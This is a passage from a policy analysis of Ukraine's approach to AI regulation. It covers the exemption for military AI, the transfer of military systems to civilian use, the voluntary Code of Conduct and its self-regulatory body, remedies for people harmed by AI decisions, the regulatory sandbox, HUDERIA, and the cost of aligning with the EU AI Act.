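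Kozhukhar and Petrenko note that Ukraine's exemption aligns with the AI Act's. The wording is similar, but the EU left military AI to governments that can regulate it themselves, while the Ukrainian government has that power and has chosen not to use it. EU membership would not require Ukraine to leave its military AI unregulated. The White Paper also exempts "the defence sector" without saying whether this includes the police, the border guard or the Security Service, and the facial recognition example depends on the answer.

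Ukraine acknowledged the risks of military AI in a submission to the UN after the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on the subject. It said it develops and uses military AI only for self-defence. It listed dangers including fully autonomous weapons and relying on AI so heavily that people lose control of critical military processes. It also warned that hastily adding immature AI to weapons, especially with flawed target identification, could kill more civilians. Ukraine noted that no multilateral framework controls the spread of such weapons, but it did not ask for the convention that the White Paper described as necessary.

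Some existing law already applies to military AI. Kovalenko and Voinov point to Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An army that adopts software quickly has less time for this check. The government's draft AI strategy aims to cut the time between confirming a military need and putting an AI system in the field to under 12 weeks by 2028 and under 8 by 2030, according to the ministry's June 2026 text. That speed may be reasonable in a war in which both sides adapt constantly, but it makes it harder to avoid the danger of haste that Ukraine described to the UN.

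### When military systems enter civilian life

Critics of a wide exclusion worry mostly about military systems that later enter civilian use. Besliu (2026) interviewed several of them for *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that checking a system only when it reaches the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or what they assumed in training. He added that governments routinely use surveillance tools built for counterterrorism against street activists. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that systems trained on classified or biased data would meet civilian standards.

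Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disagreed that military AI is ungoverned. He said that procurement, certification and operational standards are mandatory in practice, and that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the AI Act. But applying the Act then depends on someone noticing that use, and the EU has no institution that follows AI systems once their European Defence Fund projects end. The Commission told Besliu that the fund's role is limited to research and development.

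Besliu gives little evidence that technology from EU-funded projects has actually moved into civilian use. The article does not identify any system from the fund that has done so, and Hensoldt, a German defence company involved in one €18 million project, said civilians were not using its mission computers or military sensors. For the EU, the concern so far is mainly about future transfers.

Ukraine aims to move military AI into civilian use. The June draft of its AI strategy treats defence as the first stage of national AI development, building the skills, computing power and data practices that public services and the economy will use later. An earlier English draft, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, refers to transferring "battle-tested technologies to civilian markets". Both drafts propose licensing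 rules for selling defence AI to civilian customers. The ministry's draft operational plan schedules the measure on dual-use innovation and exports for December 2028. Ukraine's AI law has the same target date, so if it is late, these products could reach civilian customers before the law is in place.

The drafts include some work on ethics. The earlier one provides for legal, ethical and technical frameworks for autonomous weapons. The June version drops autonomous weapons from its list of expected results in defence, but it keeps a working group on ethics and law to write recommendations, and includes training for commanders and operators. It also requires a security assessment before state projects that use AI, but doesn't describe this as a check on human rights.

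The simulation tests and decision logs in the 2025 paper could answer part of Ajanovic's objection. If a developer had kept these records throughout a system's military use, a civilian regulator could inspect them when the system moved to civilian use. The records would also need to cover training data. Petriv and Spesyvtseva do not make this connection. The strategy has received little public scrutiny so far. According to the ministry's report, only a telecoms association took part in the June 2026 consultation, and none of its comments concerned defence.

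### Regulating the use instead

The AI Act would not apply to the drones that Ukrainian AI guides. ZN.UA's essay is therefore partly mistaken in its opening complaint that the Act was written for a world of music recommendations and loan applications. Its more useful observation is that one recognition program can steer an interceptor into an incoming Shahed drone or a strike drone into a column of vehicles. The two uses differ in who presses the button and under what rules, so the law should govern use and not the technology.

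The essay departs from this. It also proposes that Ukraine's AI law classify technologies by whether they favour attack or defence, an idea borrowed from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain. By the essay's own example, the recognition program would belong in both classes, and the essay raises but does not answer the question of which official would decide. It also proposes giving AI systems legal personality and letting them represent public authorities, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's rule that a human makes the final decision.

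The proposal on surveillance is more practical. Cameras, large datasets and algorithms let a state watch millions of people, so ZN.UA's author wants a law that defines what the state may not do to its citizens and provides for liability when officials break it. Such a law could control the use of wartime databases without restricting weapons. Kovalenko and Voinov report that experts fear tools like Clearview could lead to mass surveillance after the war. They also describe bill No. 11031, registered in February 2024, which would create a single national video monitoring system to identify suspects and wanted people, and they say it needs stronger safeguards against abuse. Because cameras and face databases will outlast martial law, a limit on their use would need to say when agencies must delete the data they collected for the war.

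## Can voluntary rules protect rights without slowing innovation?

Ukraine may not have an AI law until the end of 2028, and Petriv argues for voluntary rules until then. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions of her 2025 talk, she said Ukraine did not want to wait for a law when companies could already build transparency and risk management into their systems. Companies would report on this once a year so that people in Ukraine and abroad could check how Ukrainian businesses were using AI.

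A company can adopt safeguards without a law. It is more doubtful that voluntary rules would let the public check what companies do, because that depends on what companies have to report and who can read it.

### The Code and its 14 companies

Fourteen companies signed the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024). Its eight principles are a risk-based approach, safety and robustness, privacy and data protection, fairness, transparency, human oversight, awareness building and leadership, and respect for intellectual property. Each comes with a list of measures companies may take. Under transparency, for example, a company can tell users they are dealing with a machine. Under fairness, it can train its systems on representative data and avoid social scoring. The companies promise to apply the principles only as far as their internal policies, confidentiality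 agreements and other contracts allow.

In the initial phase, a company complies if it implements at least one example of the principles during the reporting period and describes it in its report. This low standard makes joining easier, which matters to a small company in wartime, but a firm could apparently qualify with a single staff course on cybersecurity.

On 30 June 2025, 14 companies founded a self-regulatory organisation to oversee the Code, under a Memorandum published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025). The founders include the writing assistant Grammarly, the software companies MacPaw and SoftServe, the ride-hailing service Uklon and LetsData, which detects hostile information campaigns. They are the same companies that signed the Code, except that Yieldy appears in place of BlueBird. Each member has one vote at the general meeting. CEDEM and the IT Ukraine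 Association, a trade body, run the secretariat, which reviews the reports.

Petriv coordinates the process she praises. CEDEM's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists her as the contact for companies that want to join the Code. The IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025) quotes her at the launch calling self-regulation "a bold step for Ukrainian business". Her employer also helps assess whether the companies keep their promises.

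Another founder, DroneUA, integrates drones, robotics and backup energy systems. The Code excludes the development and use of AI in national security and defence, so DroneUA's membership does not bring military drones under it. This exclusion lacks the AI Act's word "exclusively", so it is unclear whether the Code covers a product sold to both farmers and the army.

### What the public can check

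The Memorandum does not require companies to report publicly at least once a year, although the IT Ukraine Association announced that they must. Companies must send their reports to the secretariat by 31 January, and under the Code they share them with the other signatories. They must also publish something each year about how they apply the Code, but a blog post is enough.

Publishing the reports would help only a little, judging by the official report template. An outsider could learn that a company has a fairness policy, but not whether its software treats people fairly. For each principle, a company names its internal policy documents and the date it last reviewed them. Companies list only the principles they put into practice or worked on that year, and independent confirmation is optional. The Memorandum requires reports to include any violations the company found, but the template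 has no field for them.

The first reports were due by the end of January 2026. CEDEM's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, repeats the reporting duty but mentions no published reports, new members or sanctions. Web searches found no company reports either. According to dev.ua, the ministry still referred to 14 companies that month, but it was describing the organisation's founding and may not have counted companies that joined later. The secretariat may well have received reports that outsiders have not seen. Publishing even a list of the companies that filed on time would be a useful first step.

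A company that breaks the Code gets a warning and a deadline to fix the problem. The secretariat can also demand corrective action and extra reporting, and a member can temporarily lose some of its rights. There are no fines. If a company repeatedly breaks the Code or refuses to comply, the members can vote to expel it, and it can then appeal to the same members. Members therefore judge companies that may be their partners or competitors, and they have a reason to be lenient if they expect to need leniency themselves.

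### What a person harmed could do

Suppose a signatory's hiring software rejects an applicant because she is a woman. The Code requires companies to let a human review and correct AI decisions, and to let users challenge decisions with legal or other significant consequences. But if the company ignores her, she has no formal way to complain under the Memorandum. She could write to the secretariat, which could investigate, but even expelling the company would not get her the job or any compensation.

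She would still have her rights under existing law. Ukraine's personal data law protects people against automated decisions with legal consequences, and she could complain to the parliamentary human rights commissioner or go to court. The ministry has also proposed that trusted civil society groups review complaints about AI and pass them to online platforms, according to Kozhukhar and Petrenko. That might help someone whose face appears in a deepfake, but not a rejected job applicant.

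Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation never presented voluntary rules as a full substitute for law. Its *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024) describes codes of conduct as a halfway point between recommendations and binding rules. The ministry expects companies to comply out of concern for their reputation, and admits it had no better tool at the time. It also argues that an early law would protect people poorly, because the state could not track all the offenders, let alone punish them.

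That is a serious argument against passing a law nobody can enforce, but it does not make reputation a good substitute. A company's reputation suffers only if people hear about the violation, and the reporting rules make that unlikely. Petriv offered no other incentive to comply in her 2025 talk.

Petriv goes further in her 2025 paper with Spesyvtseva than in her talk. They call a binding framework the state's "primary task", especially rules on who is responsible for decisions that AI systems make or carry out. They want separate obligations for developers, providers, users and the state. So it would be unfair to say Petriv thinks voluntary rules are enough. But she and Spesyvtseva do not say who should compensate a victim or what the victim would have to prove.

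Copying the AI Act would not settle this. Under the Act, the applicant could complain to a supervisory authority and, once the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, ask for an explanation of the decision, but she would not be entitled to compensation. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, but it deals with harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination in hiring. Ukraine would need its own liability rules for AI or a clear way to apply its existing ones.

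### A "golden mean" between Brussels and Washington

Petriv and Spesyvtseva want Ukraine to find a "golden mean" between the EU's single general law and America's separate laws for particular problems. They admire the flexibility of the American approach but dislike that companies may face 50 different state regimes. They also describe a "regulatory pendulum" in which US federal policy swings between control and deregulation.

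They get the order of events wrong in part of their evidence for the pendulum. They write that the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 two months after President Trump's January 2025 order on AI, to avoid leaving the technology uncontrolled. The office actually issued it in March 2024, under President Biden, and it governed federal agencies' use of AI, not the most powerful models in general. Trump's order required the office to revise it, and the memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. American policy did change with the president, but it did not swing back to control as they describe.

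The paper is also out of date on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which it describes as a bill submitted to the Senate in January 2023. Senators first introduced the bill in June 2024, and Trump signed it in May 2025, three months before the paper came out. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

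These corrections strengthen the authors' case for narrow laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives a victim a way to act against a platform, which Ukraine's Code does not. Another of their examples would help the rejected applicant. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit that compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Ukraine could adopt a similar rule without first building the full supervisory system the AI Act requires.

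The paper's golden mean combines voluntary standards, targeted legislation and coordination between agencies. But the paper also recommends a comprehensive framework and alignment with the AI Act, which will apply in full if Ukraine joins the EU. The golden mean therefore looks more like a transition plan than a permanent alternative to the European model. Some targeted laws could remain after the transition, particularly criminal laws on subjects that the Act leaves to member states.

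### The proposals and their progress

Most of the paper's other proposals would not directly bind anyone. The table also includes sandboxes and HUDERIA, which the authors support but do not list among their ten recommendations.

| Proposal | Would it be binding? | Who would enforce it? | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the AI Act | Only through a Ukrainian law or EU membership | A regulator that Ukraine has yet to choose | A working group on the law met in June |
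| Risk framework based on the US model | Voluntary, unless agencies require it in contracts | The agency buying the system | Not among the steps the ministry listed in June |
| AI coordination council | No, it would issue recommendations | Nobody | Not among the steps the ministry listed in June |
| Shared computing for researchers | Only through the terms of grants | Presumably the ministry, as coordinator | Not among the steps the ministry listed in June |
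| Regulatory sandbox | No, companies choose to apply | The ministry and the state fund that runs it | 90 applications, of which 15 products passed review |
| HUDERIA | No | Nobody | The ministry held workshops |

The risk framework could have the most force. It would adapt a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. Petriv and Spesyvtseva suggest translating the guide, adopting it as a voluntary Ukrainian standard and recommending it to public bodies, starting with national security. State agencies could then require it when they buy AI. A company that wanted a contract with the border guard, for example, would have to follow the standard even though no law required it. The requirement would also cover security systems that the Code leaves out. The weakness of this approach is that the agency checking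 a product would also want to use it, perhaps urgently.

The coordination council has a similar problem. The paper presents it as a way to create an "independent" ethics body to monitor human rights, but the council's proposed members include the interior ministry, the Security Service, military intelligence and the national cybersecurity centre, alongside the digital ministry and the Academy of Sciences. These are among the bodies most likely to use intrusive AI. The paper reserves no seat for the human rights commissioner or for civil society. The council could help agencies agree on common methods, but another body would have to supervise them.

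The shared computing resource would mainly support innovation. The American programme it is modelled on is meant to give researchers some of the computing power that large technology companies have, while the Ukrainian version would favour security and defence teams. The state could make human rights checks a condition of its grants, although the authors do not suggest this.

Ukraine's sandbox has made the most visible progress. In its first year, 23 experts helped review products, according to dev.ua. Petriv and Spesyvtseva describe it as participation in implementing the AI Act, which overstates its similarity to the EU's sandboxes. In the EU, a sandbox participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act. Ukraine has no AI law, so its sandbox can't offer that protection and mainly gives advice on future rules. The paper gives 2 August 2026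 as the deadline for each EU country to have a sandbox running. That was the date in the Act as adopted in 2024, but the EU has since revised parts of the timetable, and the deadline never applied to Ukraine.

The authors also list the Act's conditions for using personal data in a sandbox. The system must serve a substantial public interest, the data must stay in a separate environment, and the company must delete the data when its participation ends. The authors want Ukrainian law to set clear requirements for data protection and ethical checks too. These requirements matter because Ukraine's sandbox is open to defence projects as well as health and education projects.

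HUDERIA starts from where and how people will use a system. Assessors consult the people it may affect, judge how serious the harm could be, plan how to reduce it and repeat the process as the system changes. The consultation is an advantage over the Code's reports, which rely on what a company writes about itself. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* calls Ukraine the first government in a large-scale war to pilot the method, but does not name a system that Ukraine has assessed with it. HUDERIA also does not stop a company from selling a product after identifying a serious risk.

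### Would early alignment burden a wartime industry?

Fedorov, then digital minister, said in June 2025 that Ukraine's AI market, unlike the EU's, was not developed enough to require strict regulation. He accepted that businesses still needed some legal framework, according to NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). His caution about strict regulation is reasonable, since a startup that has lost staff to the army has less time for paperwork than a German competitor. Petriv and Spesyvtseva do not estimate what aligning with EU rules would cost.

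The burden of alignment would be uneven. Purely military systems fall outside the AI Act, and most civilian products carry few duties under it. Exporters must meet EU rules in the EU market whatever Ukraine decides. MacPaw told Komersant Ukrainian that it saw the initiative as preparation for European regulation. The founder of EVE.calls, which makes voice software and has worked on projects in Europe, told Ukrainska Pravda that joining was "an investment in trust". Alignment would cost the most for a small company that sells a high-risk product only in Ukraine. Ukraine could align early without introducing penalties early, and it would gain little by imposing duties that the EU has postponed.

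Oleksandr Krakovetsky, who runs the software company DevRain, raised the cost objection against the voluntary scheme itself. He told Ukrainska Pravda that the Memorandum has no legal force and that following all its principles would make any real project too slow and expensive. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with a Code that initially accepts one example as compliance. His proposed replacement is more persuasive, with companies assessing low-risk products themselves and independent experts certifying those that affect people's lives and safety.

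That is close to the AI Act's approach, and it would spare most companies the heaviest costs. But Ukraine would need enough qualified assessors, and small companies would need help to prepare. The White Paper promised small businesses and startups some preference in the sandbox, and a legal advice platform for companies that do not get in. In March 2026 Kozhukhar and Petrenko still described the platform as a plan. The sandbox had passed only 15 products in a year, so most companies will have to prepare for the AI Act some other way.
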